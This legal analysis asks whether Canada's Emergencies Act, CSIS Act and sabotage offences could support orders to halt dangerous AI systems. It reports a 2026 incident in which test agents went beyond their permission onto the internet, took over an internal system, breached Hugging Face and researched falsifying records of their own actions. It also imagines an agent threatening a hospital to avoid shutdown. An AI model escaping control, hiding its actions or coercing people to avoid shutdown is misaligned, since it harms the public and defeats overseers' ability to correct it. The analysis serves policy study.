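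A harder case would be an agent that made a political demand, for example by threatening to cut off a city's power unless the government repealed a law. If a person had given the agent that goal, the purpose would be the person's and this part of the definition would apply as usual. If nobody had, a court would have to decide whether the software itself could have a political purpose. The text does not rule this out, but the exclusion for lawful advocacy, protest and dissent suggests that Parliament was thinking of people.

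The overthrow clause may better fit some fears about losing control of AI. Its first part covers activities directed toward undermining the system of government "by covert unlawful acts", and it requires neither violence nor a political objective. An AI system that secretly took over government computers so that officials could not govern would nearly fit that description. The clause would not cover AI agents that only resisted being switched off, because a company's power to stop its own software is not part of the system of government.

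### Whether a developer's recklessness could supply the purpose

If the software has no relevant purpose, the government might look to the company that ran it. In criminal law, a person is reckless if they see a risk of harm and take it anyway. The Hugging Face incident gives some support for accusing OpenAI of recklessness. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

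The chronology in OpenAI's technical report supports this. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to one of the hacking tests, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal system, so they took the system offline and made repairs. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were on the public internet again the next day.

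This may still fall short of recklessness. OpenAI says the people leading the response in early July did not know about the message board or understand how significant it was. If so, they failed to see a risk they perhaps should have seen, which is closer to negligence. The evidence comes mostly from the company, so a court would want to know what particular employees understood at the time.

Even proof that a developer was reckless would not satisfy the serious-violence limb, which requires violence to serve a political, religious or ideological objective. A reckless developer accepts a risk of harm in pursuit of another goal, such as a better product or a research result.

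An argument based on sabotage becomes much stronger once the developer knows what its agents are doing. Suppose a company learns that its agents are shutting down hospitals and refuses to stop them. Canadian criminal law generally treats a person who knows that a result is virtually certain as intending it. The company would probably still have no political aim, so the serious-violence limb would still not be met. The government has little need for an AI halt order when a company switches off its own agents, as OpenAI began to do on 19 July. It would need one most when a developer refused to act, and a refusal is also good evidence of intent.

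### How Canadian law defines sabotage

Sabotage may be the government's best ground for an attack carried out with AI, because it requires neither violence nor a political aim. The government did not rely on it in 2022, so the convoy rulings do not interpret the word, and the CSIS Act does not define it. The natural place to look for a definition is the Criminal Code, which Parliament amended through the *Countering Foreign Interference Act* (2024).

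Section 52 of the Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (2024), in the version in force since 19 August 2024, contains the general sabotage offence. The offence requires a prohibited act done "with the intent to endanger" the safety, security or defence of Canada, or the safety or security of foreign forces lawfully in the country. Prohibited acts include any act or omission that "impairs the efficiency or impedes the working" of machinery, apparatus or another thing, or that damages or destroys property. An attack that stops a machine from working can therefore be sabotage even if it doesn't damage the machine.

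The earlier wording, in the Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (2019), required an act "for a purpose prejudicial to" the same interests. One could argue from that phrase that the accused only had to intend an immediate result, such as stopping a train, which was in fact bad for Canada's safety. The new wording requires an intent to endanger. Department of Justice Canada's *Questions and Answers* on the bill describes the change as adding a requirement, so the department evidently thought it altered the mental element of the offence.

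The 2024 statute also created a separate offence for essential infrastructure. Section 52.1 of the Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985), as amended, makes it a crime to interfere with access to such infrastructure or to cause it to be "lost, inoperable, unsafe or unfit for use". The infrastructure can be public or private, and includes energy, water, health services, transport, finance, food, government operations, and information and communication technology. Cabinet can add to the list by regulation.

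This offence also requires intent to endanger Canada's safety, security or defence, to endanger foreign forces lawfully present in Canada, or to put the health or safety of at least part of the public at serious risk. The third matters for AI attacks because an attacker who targets one city's water supply may have no interest in national defence. Both offences exempt people who cause disruption during a protest without intending any of the listed harms. Dominic LeBlanc, the minister who answered questions on the bill in the House of Commons in May 2024, said "there has to be an intent to harm" (openparliament.ca).

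"Sabotage" in the CSIS Act does not necessarily have the same meaning. That Act refers to sabotage "detrimental to the interests of Canada", which describes an effect, and it used the word four decades before the new offences existed. The 2024 statute also amended the section of the CSIS Act that contains the definition, but Parliament did not link the two. The government could argue that the word covers any serious disabling of important systems, whatever the cause.

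The case for requiring intent is stronger. People ordinarily use "sabotage" for deliberate acts, and even the older criminal offence required a purpose. The Federal Court of Appeal relied on the Criminal Code to interpret "serious violence", another undefined term in the same definition, and said that the same words should normally mean the same thing across statutes. A court that followed this approach would probably hold that an accidental attack by runaway agents is not sabotage, however much damage it does.

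A deliberate attack that uses an AI model to disable electricity or water supplies easily meets the test, because the attackers intend at least a serious risk to part of the public. The case of a criminal gang that locks a hospital's computers for ransom is less certain. The gang has no political aim, so the serious-violence part of the test does not apply. Whether the attack is sabotage depends on whether the gang intends to put patients at risk, perhaps to increase the pressure to pay, or hopes the hospital will pay before anyone is in danger.

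Another new offence, section 52.2, covers anyone who makes, possesses, sells or distributes a device, including a computer program, "intending that it be used or knowing that it will be used" for sabotage. Department of Justice Canada's *Fact Sheet* also says that a device can be a computer program. Someone who builds an AI agent to attack power stations is plainly covered. The developer of a general-purpose model usually is not, because knowing that somebody might misuse the model is not enough. Parliament included knowledge in this offence but did not mention recklessness, which is a further reason to doubt that a careless developer would count as a saboteur.

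### A hospital or power grid that stops working

A cyberattack can disable a hospital or a power grid without breaking any equipment. If the government relies on the serious violence part of the definition, it would have to show that such an attack qualifies, and the Federal Court of Appeal refused to treat making infrastructure unusable as equivalent to damaging it.

The best argument that such an attack is serious violence is based on the harm to people. If a hospital loses its systems during operations and patients are injured, the attack meets the bodily-harm threshold whether or not the computers were damaged. The definition of terrorist activity that the appeal judges used as a guide includes acts that endanger a person's life or cause a serious risk to public health, without mentioning physical force. The judges' concern for protesters also has little relevance to someone who secretly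 disables a hospital. The Federal Court of Appeal accepted the example of homes losing their heat, which suggests that the loss of an essential service helps make an attack on property serious.

The best argument on the other side is the wording. "Violence" ordinarily means physical force, and the heating example assumed that somebody had destroyed or damaged infrastructure. Parliament can cover loss of use expressly, as it did with the word "inoperable" in the 2024 offence, but the serious-violence limb has no similar word. On this view, an attack that engineers can reverse by restarting the system is an interruption of service, and any injuries that result, however terrible, do not turn the interruption into violence.

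For the hospital, the first argument seems better, at least where the attackers knew that patients would be hurt. It would be odd if poisoning a patient's drip were violence but remotely changing the dose were not. A power grid is a harder case because the effects of an attack vary. A two-hour failure in summer is mostly an inconvenience, while several days without heat in a Manitoba winter could kill people. A cabinet facing either attack could avoid much of this dispute by relying on sabotage as well, since that part of the definition does not require violence.

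### If the victim were a Canadian utility

Suppose the agents in the July 2026 incident had broken into a Canadian electricity company instead of Hugging Face, also to pass a test. If they had only looked around and copied files, the break-in would fit the definition poorly, though it would have been a serious crime if a person had done it. Nothing would have stopped working, nobody would have been hurt, and copying files to pass a test is not espionage in the usual sense of collecting secrets for a rival or a foreign power.

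If the agents had caused a blackout, the harm would meet much more of the definition. It could resemble sabotage, and perhaps serious violence if people had died in the cold. The required purpose would still be missing, because the agents would have caused the blackout while trying to improve a test score, and OpenAI would not have wanted it.

The remaining limb covers foreign-influenced activities and requires neither a particular purpose nor violence. OpenAI is an American company, and a blackout would certainly harm Canada's interests. The activity must also be "clandestine or deceptive". The agents' conduct arguably was, since Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions and succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts examined. This is probably the government's best argument on these facts.

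Calling an American company's runaway AI "foreign influenced" is still not a strong argument. The CSIS Act does not define the phrase, but it suggests that a foreign government or some other outside party is shaping events. An American company that has lost control of its software is not influencing anything. If foreign origin were enough, any faulty foreign product that hid its own errors and harmed Canadians could become a security threat. Such a broad reading is unlikely to succeed, because the Federal Court of Appeal insisted that governments strictly adhere to the Emergencies Act's "exacting requirements". The argument does not apply to the imagined runaway-agents case, where the company and the data centre are both in Canada.

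Cabinet, however, may not know at first who or what is responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July, and four days is a long time during a blackout. Ministers might suspect a hostile state or a terrorist group, and cabinet needs only reasonable grounds to believe there is a threat, not proof. The legal case for an emergency could therefore look stronger before anyone discovered that the attackers were runaway software. But not knowing who is behind an attack is not itself evidence of a political motive. Ministers would need credible information pointing to a hostile actor, such as a claim of responsibility or a match with a known group's earlier attacks.

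### Foreign services and dangers that have not happened yet

The foreign service is difficult to classify because its operator could be almost anyone. If a foreign state secretly used an AI service to deceive or threaten Canadians, the foreign-influenced limb would apply even without violence, as long as this harmed Canada's interests. If the operator were an ordinary company openly selling a product that turned out to be dangerous, no limb would clearly apply. The location of the computers makes little difference to this part of the test, though it matters much more to whether an order would work.

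A foreseen danger can count as a threat to the security of Canada before any harm occurs. Three parts of the definition cover activities "directed toward" a harm, so a group still preparing an AI attack on a water system can already be a threat. But a developer training a risky model is not preparing an attack. The company may be taking a terrible gamble, and its own engineers may have warned it, but a disaster would mean its plan had failed. Such a danger is more like an accident, which the Act treats as a ground for a different kind of emergency.

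## The Act's other three kinds of emergency and how AI would fit them

An AI crisis that is not a threat to the security of Canada could still qualify as one of the Act's other three kinds of emergency: public welfare, international or war. A public welfare emergency can arise from an accident, so it seems the best fit for runaway agents, which do harm that nobody intended.

No Canadian government has declared any of these three kinds of emergency, and no court has had to interpret their definitions. The main evidence of what the definitions mean is the wording of the Act and what ministers and other parliamentarians said about the bill in 1987 and 1988, so applying them to AI requires inference.

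### What can cause a public welfare emergency

Section 5 of the Act limits the causes of a public welfare emergency to fire, flood or "other natural phenomenon", disease, and "accident or pollution". The cause must be "real or imminent".

The event must also cause, or be capable of causing, danger to life or property, social disruption, or an interruption in the flow of essential goods, services or resources. The harm must be serious enough to amount to a national emergency.

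The list of causes has no general category for other disasters, and the phrase "other natural phenomenon" does not cover software. The consequences are broad enough to include almost any serious failure of hospitals, banks or power supplies, so whether an AI crisis qualifies depends mostly on what caused it.

The bill seems to have been broader at first. In November 1987 Len Hopkins, a Liberal member, said it listed a breakdown in the flow of essential goods and services alongside accident and pollution, according to the Parliament of Canada's House of Commons Debates on the *Emergencies Act* (1987). Derek Blackburn of the New Democratic Party read it much the same way, and both worried that a government could use it against strikes. Under that wording, cabinet could have declared an emergency over an AI-caused blackout without asking whether the cause was an accident.

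The Parliament of Canada's House of Commons Debates on the *Emergencies Act* (1988) record that a committee then tightened all four definitions and barred cabinet from using public welfare powers to end a labour dispute. In the final text, a breakdown in essential services can be a consequence of a public welfare emergency but not its cause. This history makes it hard to argue that serious disruption alone is enough to declare one.

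### Whether runaway agents are an "accident"

The Act does not define "accident", which ordinarily means a harmful event that nobody intended. Perrin Beatty, the bill's sponsor, gave the example of "a massive chemical spill". William Kelly, who sponsored it in the Senate, spoke of emergencies brought on by people through "chemical spills, contagion, major accidents, and so on", according to the Parliament of Canada's Senate Debates on the *Emergencies Bill* (April 1988). Neither mentioned a computer failure, which is unsurprising for the 1980s.

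Runaway agents fit the ordinary meaning of "accident" well. The company in the imagined case did not want its agents to do what they did, and it lost control of them. Its carelessness would not change this, because many chemical spills also follow ignored warnings and people still call them accidents. The length of the harm would not matter either, since harm from a spill can also last for days.

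One objection is that the agents' conduct looks deliberate. To the victim, a break-in like the one at Hugging Face is an attack, and it may seem strange to call it an accident just because a machine carried it out.

But the law normally decides whether harm was accidental by asking what people intended. A court that declined to find a political purpose in software when applying the definition of a security threat would have little reason to find a guilty intention in it here. It could conceivably hold that the agents acted deliberately but without a political aim, so that their actions were neither an accident nor serious violence under that definition. The government would then have no suitable declaration for a disaster that no person wanted, so a court would probably avoid this reading if the text allowed.

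The other objection is that courts often interpret a word in light of the words listed with it, and "accident" is listed with pollution, disease, fire and flood, which are all physical events. On this reading, an explosion at a chemical plant would be an accident under the Act, but software breaking into other computers would not, at least until something physical went wrong.

None of the items on the list requires an enemy. Kelly used this to distinguish public welfare emergencies, which he said involve "no threat to the security of the state", from public order emergencies, which he described as the actions of a relatively small number of people. Parliament also did not limit "accident" to industrial accidents. And software can cause one of the consequences Parliament listed, a breakdown in essential services, without damaging any equipment.

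The wider reading seems stronger where agents cut off heat, water or medical care, because the danger to people is then as physical as the danger from a spill. It is weaker where they only copy data or take websites offline. The Hugging Face incident would not qualify under either reading because it was far too small to be a national emergency.

If an AI developer's agents start disabling hospitals by accident and the developer knowingly lets them continue, the harm is no longer accidental, and sabotage becomes the better argument for declaring an emergency.

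A deliberate attack is not an accident. Kelly put terrorist attacks on "electrical, natural gas and telecommunications systems" in the public order category. An attack might still fit the definition if it caused something else on the list. Attackers who used an AI model to open the gates of a dam would cause a flood, and attackers who altered the chemicals at a water plant might cause pollution. The definition does not depend on who caused a flood or why. A power failure is not on the list, so this argument would not cover an attack that only cut off power.

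### An outbreak that somebody creates with AI

An outbreak of a dangerous virus made with the help of an AI model would count as disease, since the definition does not depend on whether the virus came from nature, a laboratory leak or a deliberate release. Imminent disease also counts, so Cabinet could act before anyone fell ill if it had good evidence that a release was about to happen.

A deliberate release with a political aim could also be a public order emergency. Kelly mentioned terrorists with "bacterial agents" when he explained that category. Relying on disease as the ground for an emergency has a practical advantage, because doctors can identify an outbreak long before anyone knows who started it.

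This route may still be of limited use for an AI halt order. The emergency would be the disease, and cabinet may only make orders it reasonably believes are necessary to deal with the emergency. Stopping the AI model would be easy to justify if other people were using it to make more of the virus, but much harder if the model had already done all the harm it was likely to do.

### When a foreseen accident is "imminent"

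The words "real or imminent" mean that cabinet does not have to wait for an accident to happen, just as it would not have to wait for an approaching hurricane to reach Halifax. The damage can be uncertain too, because the Act only requires that the event "may result" in danger.

But Parliament used "may" only for the consequences. The accident itself has to be real or imminent, and "imminent" ordinarily means about to happen. In the foreseen-danger case, the training run is about to start, but starting it is a deliberate act and might be harmless. The accident would be the escape, which could come months later or never.

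The government could reply that the meaning of "imminent" should depend on the stakes. If an escape could kill many people and could not be undone, waiting until it was nearly certain would defeat the purpose of an emergency law. This is a serious argument, especially as software can spread faster than cabinet can meet, but the definition does not provide for weighing likelihood against harm. If a one in ten chance of disaster at some unknown date counted as an imminent accident, so would many of the risks that governments handle through ordinary regulation. The Federal Court of Appeal has insisted on strict adherence to the Act's requirements, so the narrower reading is more likely to succeed.

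A record of recent failures would help the government more than a general forecast. OpenAI made repairs in early July 2026, for example, but its agents were back on the public internet a day after the tests resumed. A government that knew beforehand that the repairs were inadequate could have argued convincingly that another escape was imminent, but it would still have needed evidence that the escape might cause a national emergency.

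### Why Canada did not declare an emergency over COVID-19

The federal government came closest to declaring a public welfare emergency in the spring of 2020. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau said on 17 March that his government was considering using the Act, according to Mondaq's *COVID-19 The Power of the Government in a Public Health Emergency*. On 8 April he wrote to the provincial and territorial premiers to ask for their views.

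He wrote because the Act requires cabinet to consult the government of every province where the direct effects occur before declaring a public welfare emergency. CHEK News described the letter as a necessary step towards a declaration, while a spokeswoman for the prime minister called it procedural, as The Canadian Press (2020) reported. Trudeau had not signalled that he wanted to use the Act.

CTV News' *Majority of premiers oppose using Emergencies Act after PM consults* reported that the premiers had little debate when they spoke to Trudeau the next evening, because they agreed that the Act was unnecessary. On 14 April, Saskatchewan premier Scott Moe replied on behalf of them all that using it was "neither necessary nor advisable" at that time, according to Public Safety Canada's *Emergency Management Act and Emergencies Act* (2021). The same briefing says that the government had still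 not decided and that consultations could continue, but the government never made a declaration.

COVID-19 was clearly a disease, but the rest of the test was a problem. Public Safety Canada's *Emergency Management Act and Emergencies Act* (2020), a ministerial briefing from that July, listed three conditions, including that the provinces lacked the capacity or authority to cope and that no other federal law would work. But provinces were already using their own emergency powers.

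The premiers had no veto, because the pandemic affected the whole country. But their letters would have been awkward evidence in court for a government that claimed the provinces could not manage.

The answer might be different in an AI crisis. Provinces have public health departments and long experience of epidemics, but their premiers would find it harder to claim that they could stop software from attacking computers across the country. Still, the pandemic suggests that a crisis can clearly fit the Act's list of causes without leading to a declaration.

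The duty to consult could also cause trouble in an AI crisis. If the direct effects occur only or mainly in one province, cabinet cannot declare a public welfare emergency until that province's government says the crisis exceeds its capacity or authority. This rule depends on where the effects occur, even if the machines are elsewhere. If agents in a Quebec data centre disabled hospitals throughout Canada, cabinet would have to consult the affected provinces but would not need Quebec's agreement. If the agents caused a blackout only in Manitoba, cabinet would need Manitoba's agreement.

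When a public order emergency affects several provinces, cabinet can consult a province after the declaration if consulting it first would endanger the plan. The Act has no such exception for public welfare emergencies. In 2020 the premiers took six days to send a joint reply, which would be very slow for a crisis caused by software. But consultation may not need to take that long. Kelly worried about the same delay in 1988, and officials told him that the government would have to at least "notify" the affected provinces beforehand. If notifying them is enough, a few urgent telephone calls might do.

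### Threats and attacks from abroad

An international emergency must involve Canada and at least one other country. Under section 27, it must arise from "acts of intimidation or coercion" or from "the real or imminent use of serious force or violence". This is wider in some ways than the serious-violence part of the security definition, because it does not require a political, religious or ideological aim, and intimidation or coercion can be enough without violence.

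The original bill also covered threats against any country in which Canada or one of its allies had political, economic or security interests. In *Bill C-77 (Emergency Powers)* (1987), the Canadian Civil Liberties Association asked whether an insurrection in Indonesia could justify emergency powers in Canada because it threatened Dutch economic interests. Parliament removed that wording from the bill, and the emergency must now involve Canada itself.

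The sponsors had conflicts between states in mind. Beatty told the House of Commons that only "a global crisis of major proportions" could qualify, even under the wider wording of the original bill. Kelly's example was the Cuban missile crisis. Beatty later told senators that this part of the Act would let Canada take gradual measures with its allies, whereas the old law offered only the more provocative War Measures Act (Parliament of Canada, Senate Debates on the *Emergencies Bill*, 31 May 1988).

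A foreign state's use of AI could meet this definition. Suppose the state used AI agents to shut down Canadian power stations and promised to continue until Canada lifted its sanctions. That would clearly be coercion, even if the agents damaged no equipment. If the state attacked in secret and demanded nothing, coercion would be harder to show, and the government would have to rely on "serious force or violence". It would then face the same dispute about whether disabling a system is violence. The word "force" might help the government, since the security definition does not contain it, but it also usually suggests something physical.

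An ordinary foreign company is less likely to qualify. If a defect in its AI service harmed Canadians, nobody would be coercing Canada or using force against it, since the phrase "use of" force implies that somebody is employing it. A company might come closer if it threatened to cut off Canadian hospitals that depended on its service unless Parliament dropped a proposed law. One could call that coercion, but a court would probably want more than hard bargaining by a private business, given the kind of crisis Parliament discussed.

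The definition of an international emergency does not state who must do the intimidating, so it might cover threats by an AI. For example, an AI agent running abroad might threaten to keep a Canadian hospital offline unless the agent's operators promised not to shut it down. The serious-violence argument would fail because that demand is not political, but an international emergency does not require a political demand. The government could argue that the threat was an act of coercion and that the emergency involved both countries. This argument is consistent with the text, but it is far from anything the Act's sponsors described, and a court could reasonably answer that only people and states coerce.

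### When a cyberattack would be a war

Section 37 defines a war emergency as "war or other armed conflict, real or imminent", that involves Canada or any of its allies and is serious enough to be a national emergency. Declaring one gives cabinet by far the widest powers in the Act, so a government might be tempted to do so for an AI crisis that fitted none of the Act's other categories.

The Act does not define "armed conflict" or mention cyber operations. A common approach in international law is to compare the scale and effects of a cyber operation with those of an ordinary military attack. By that standard, a state that used AI to make trains collide or chemical plants explode, killing many people, might well have started an armed conflict, while one that stole government files would not have. Governments have not settled how to treat cases in between, such as disabling a country's banks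 or electricity for weeks. A Canadian court might look to international law for guidance, but the Act does not require it to.

The case would be much easier if AI attacks formed part of a conventional war, because nobody would then need to decide whether the software was a weapon. An attack on an ally could also count, but its effects in Canada would still have to amount to a national emergency. The civil liberties association complained in 1987 that the bill left the meaning of "ally" unclear, and the Act still does not define the word.

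Runaway agents do not fit the definition of a war emergency, because an accident is not a war. This part of the Act also seems unsuitable for an AI system that turned against the government from inside Canada. The War Measures Act had covered insurrection, and Beatty pointed out to the Senate that the new definition did not. That omission suggests Parliament wanted later governments to treat internal threats as public order emergencies.

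### Which kind fits each AI case

| AI case | Best fit | When the argument fails |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway agents | Public welfare, as an accident | A court limits "accident" to physical events, or the developer knowingly lets the agents continue |
| Deliberate attack | Public order, or international if a foreign state is responsible | The attackers have no political aim, no foreign state is involved, and they do not intend to endanger anyone |
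| Foreseen danger | Public welfare, if the accident is imminent | The escape is possible but there is no good evidence that it is about to happen |
| Foreign service | International if a state uses it to coerce or attack Canada; public welfare if it harms Canadians by accident | The service works as its operator intends, and nobody is using it to threaten or attack Canada |

An accident involving a foreign service could be a public welfare emergency, because the definition does not require the accident to happen in Canada. Radioactive fallout from a foreign reactor would presumably qualify, and a faulty foreign AI system that disabled Canadian hospitals is similar.

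If ministers did not yet know whether a hostile state or runaway software had caused a blackout, they might not have to choose one kind of emergency. Beatty told the House in 1987 that in extreme situations a government could use two or more parts of the Act at once, so cabinet could in principle declare both a public welfare emergency and an international one. Each declaration would need its own reasonable grounds. The two would also rest on conflicting accounts of the same event, which a court might find hard to accept unless the evidence supported both. Two declarations make more sense for two separate problems, such as a foreign cyberattack and an outbreak of disease.

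None of the Act's four kinds of emergency clearly covers a dangerous AI system that might escape one day, or a foreign AI service that openly sells harmful capabilities to anyone. Those cases would probably need a new statute. The civil liberties association argued in 1987 that Parliament should generally handle emergencies by passing a narrow law when each one arises. Kelly replied in the Senate that such laws might be no better for civil rights, because Parliament would write them while emotions were high. His objection is weaker when the danger is still months away, since Parliament would have time to debate the law calmly.

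## The national emergency test and the duty to use ordinary law first

To justify using the Act, an AI crisis must fit one of its four kinds of emergency and also meet section 3's definition of a national emergency. In January 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal held that the convoy protests failed the national emergency test, because cabinet had no reasonable grounds to believe that they were more than the provinces could handle or that existing law could not deal with them. The court separately ruled against the government on threats to the security of Canada, so the government must win on both points at the Supreme Court to save the Proclamation.

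The last-resort requirement is probably the hardest part of the definition to meet for AI. Canada has no general AI statute, but several ordinary laws could stop some AI systems, and cabinet would have to explain why those laws were not enough.

### Urgency and danger to people

A national emergency has to be "urgent and critical". The convoy probably was, since Mosley agreed in the Federal Court that the situation was critical and that governments needed to resolve it urgently. AI agents shutting down hospitals would easily meet this part of the test.

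The crisis must also seriously endanger Canadians' lives, health or safety on a scale beyond what a province can handle, or seriously threaten the government's ability to preserve Canada's "sovereignty, security and territorial integrity".

In 2022 the government relied on danger to Canadians but had little evidence of it. The appeal judges found nothing in the government's section 58 explanation to Parliament to suggest that anyone's health or safety was seriously at stake, and added that the government had barely argued the point. Their finding may be slightly harsh, because the explanation did say that a flood of calls to Ottawa's 911 line had hampered the police response to other emergencies. But the government concentrated on lost trade, which does not endanger anyone's health.

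A cabinet dealing with an AI crisis would need to avoid the same mistake. If AI agents corrupted the records of several banks, even enormous losses might not satisfy this part of section 3. The government would have to show how the failure was affecting people, for example by preventing them from buying food or medicine.

The sovereignty route covers serious threats to the government's ability to preserve Canada's "sovereignty, security and territorial integrity", and it does not require the crisis to be beyond a province's capacity or authority. The government never argued in court that the convoy posed such a threat, although its explanation to Parliament repeated the phrase. An AI attack that disabled military communications or border controls might qualify. A strict reader could object that the "and" requires a threat to all three, and that a cyberattack does not threaten territory. The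 convoy courts had no reason to decide this. It seems more natural to read the phrase as describing one general responsibility, as the Act's preamble does.

### When a crisis is beyond a province

The government argued that a province's authority means its power to make laws, while its capacity means its practical ability to cope. On this view, Ottawa's overwhelmed police were evidence of incapacity. The government also relied on the singular in "a province" to argue that it was enough that the crisis crossed provincial borders so that no single province could end it, or that at least one province had said it could not cope.

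The Federal Court of Appeal rejected this reading. Under the federal Interpretation Act the singular includes the plural, and the French text of section 3 refers to "provinces". The court also pointed out that no province can act outside its own borders, so every problem that crossed a border would qualify under the government's reading.

The requests for help from Alberta and Manitoba did not help the government's argument. By the morning of 14 February both provinces thought the Act was unnecessary, and there was no evidence that cabinet had relied on their requests. The court regarded federal help as a normal part of a federation. It cited a working paper that the government published with the original bill in 1987, which treated federal help as part of a province's own capacity if that help needed no exceptional powers. An AI attack might therefore not exceed a province's capacity if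 federal cybersecurity specialists could help the province stop it.

The court was equally firm that section 3 refers to what a province can do, not what it is willing to do. Ottawa cannot use the Act to override a province that chooses not to use its powers, or that uses them in a way federal ministers dislike.

This could be a serious obstacle in the runaway-agents case. Suppose the agents are in a Quebec data centre and are disabling hospitals in five provinces. During the pandemic, provinces used their own emergency laws to close businesses, so Quebec could probably close a data centre. If it refused, the federal government would be trying to override a province that had the power to act, which the court said it may not do.

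The government could reasonably answer that the provinces whose hospitals were failing had no authority over a building in Quebec and really did lack the capacity to deal with the emergency. The court was also discussing a crisis that mainly called for police to enforce the criminal law, where it is easy to say that each province should decide for itself. A later court might distinguish a case in which one province's inaction was endangering patients in the others. If it did not, cabinet would have to argue that the attack threatened Canada's sovereignty and security.

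### What the provinces told cabinet in 2022

Cabinet consulted the provinces on the morning of 14 February, a few hours before the Proclamation. Most said they had the capacity and authority to handle the situation and that using the Act would be divisive and unnecessary. Only Ontario, British Columbia, and Newfoundland and Labrador appear to have supported using it, and only for a limited time.

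The court accepted that cabinet cannot wait indefinitely for the provinces to decide. But neither the memorandum to the prime minister nor the explanation to Parliament responded to what the provinces had said, which the court called a "serious deficiency".

The rules differ with the kind of emergency and appear in sections 14, 25, 35 and 44 of the Act.

| Kind of emergency | Whom cabinet must consult | When a province must first say that it cannot cope |
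|---|---|---|
| Public welfare | Every province where the direct effects occur | When the direct effects are confined to that province or occur mainly there |
| Public order | Every province where the effects occur, though sometimes after the declaration | When the effects are confined to that province |
| International or war | Every province, as far as cabinet thinks appropriate and practicable | Never |

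The difference between "confined to" and "mainly" could determine whether cabinet has to wait for a province. If runaway agents blacked out most of Manitoba and a few towns in Saskatchewan, cabinet could not declare a public welfare emergency until Manitoba said it could not cope. If a terrorist group caused the same blackout, cabinet could declare a public order emergency without that statement.

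When a public welfare or public order declaration covers only part of the country, cabinet can use its powers only "with respect to that area". If the harm were confined to Manitoba and the computers were in Quebec, the government would have to argue that an order to a Quebec data centre was made with respect to Manitoba because its purpose was to protect people there. The argument is plausible, but that is not the obvious meaning of the phrase. The Act does not apply this limit to international or war emergencies.

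### What the last-resort requirement demands

A parliamentary committee added the requirement that no other Canadian law could deal with the situation effectively, after critics said the original bill had too few safeguards. Bud Bradley, the defence minister's parliamentary secretary, told the House that one element of the new definition was "the inadequacy of the normal legal framework".

The Federal Court of Appeal also gave a constitutional reason for taking the requirement seriously. Canada's constitution divides powers between Parliament and the provinces, and a federal emergency temporarily suspends that division. The government cannot justify that suspension just by showing that emergency orders would be convenient or useful.

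The government won part of the argument. It said that cabinet should consider federal law as a whole, without checking every statute, and ask whether that law would end the crisis safely and in time. Nobody disputed this, and the judges agreed that the requirement should not be a "straitjacket". Ministers facing an AI attack would therefore not have to wait for lawyers to review every federal statute.

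The government lost because it did not explain in its documents what was wrong with the existing law. The court listed several Criminal Code offences that police could have used, including assault, blocking a highway and disobeying a court order. On 14 February an Ontario court had also issued an injunction that ordered compliance with Ottawa's by-laws and directed police to help enforce it. Government lawyers later argued that the law on riots and unlawful assemblies applies only once people have gathered, and that soldiers had neither the training nor the equipment to help. Those may be good points, but the government had not included them in the memorandum or the explanation, and the court would not let it add reasons afterwards.

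Events also weakened the government's case. Police had reopened the Ambassador Bridge on 13 February with the help of an injunction. An RCMP situation report of 14 February described most of the protests outside Ottawa as successfully managed through communication and negotiation. The Alberta government had itself supplied tow trucks at Coutts.

This evidence has weaknesses. The situation report seems to date from a few hours after the Proclamation, so ministers could not have read it before deciding. Windsor declared a state of emergency the day after the bridge reopened, which suggests local officials did not think the danger was over. But it was public knowledge that the bridge had reopened, and the memorandum to the prime minister mentioned it, so the court did not need hindsight to ask why the same approach would fail elsewhere.

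### Policing failures and the government's reply

In Ottawa, ordinary law was plainly not working. The Commission and the courts agreed about this and disagreed about what followed from it.

Justice Rouleau described a series of policing failures and governments' failure to cooperate. Ottawa's police had expected most of the protesters to leave after the first weekend. Ontario's government was reluctant to join the political talks that federal and city leaders wanted. Rouleau thought that better policing and cooperation could probably have prevented the emergency. He still concluded that by 14 February cabinet could reasonably believe that existing powers were no longer effective.

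The appeal judges took the same failures as evidence that Ottawa needed more police rather than new legal powers. Ontario could have sent provincial officers, and an Ontario statute allowed police forces to urgently appoint officers from other provinces. RCMP officers can enforce the Criminal Code anywhere in Canada, although by custom they leave this to the provincial police in Ontario. The court agreed with Mosley that the emergency orders had not increased the police's operational capacity.

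RCMP Commissioner Brenda Lucki wrote in a 14 February email that "we have not yet exhausted all available tools" under existing legislation. The court said that she had "advised Cabinet" of this, but the email it cited went to the public safety minister's chief of staff. Neither her opinion nor the police plan for clearing downtown Ottawa had reached the ministers' crisis meeting on 13 February. This makes cabinet's mistake easier to understand, but it also suggests that ministers decided without the most relevant information about whether ordinary policing could succeed.

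The government replies that a law that exists but is not working is not effective. This is a persuasive reading of section 3. An offence that nobody enforces does not help the residents of a blockaded street, and Parliament chose the word "effectively" when it could have asked only whether another law applied.

But the reply is incomplete unless emergency powers would fix whatever is preventing enforcement. The government's best example is the power to make tow-truck operators provide their services, which the court seems to have given too little weight. Still, one useful power does not show that the other orders were necessary, and Alberta had found tow trucks without that power.

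A similar argument could arise over AI. If a court had ordered a developer to switch off its agents and the police did not know how to carry out the order, the government could truthfully say that ordinary law was failing. It would then have to show that an emergency order would bring in people with the right skills, because repeating the court's order to the developer would not help much.

### Criminal law and court orders

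Criminal law covers some AI accidents that are not threats to the security of Canada. The Criminal Code makes it mischief to wilfully interfere with the lawful use of computer data. For this offence, "wilfully" includes recklessness, so a developer that let its AI agents continue after learning that they were breaking into hospital computers could be guilty even if it did not want to hurt anyone.

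Prosecuting the developer would not stop the agents, but a search might. A judge can issue a warrant to seize computers as evidence of a crime, and seizing them would stop any agents running on them. The warrant would then act as an indirect AI halt order. It would work for a few machines in a known building, but much less well for a system spread across several data centres.

An injunction is more direct. A hospital under attack from runaway agents could ask a superior court to order the agents' developer to shut them down, and judges can hear urgent applications within hours.

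Courts can also make orders against companies that did nothing wrong. In *Google v. Equustek* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order requiring Google to remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide. In 2021 the Federal Court of Appeal upheld an order requiring Canadian internet providers to block a pirate television service. A court could perhaps similarly order internet providers to block a harmful foreign AI service, though determined users might get around the block.

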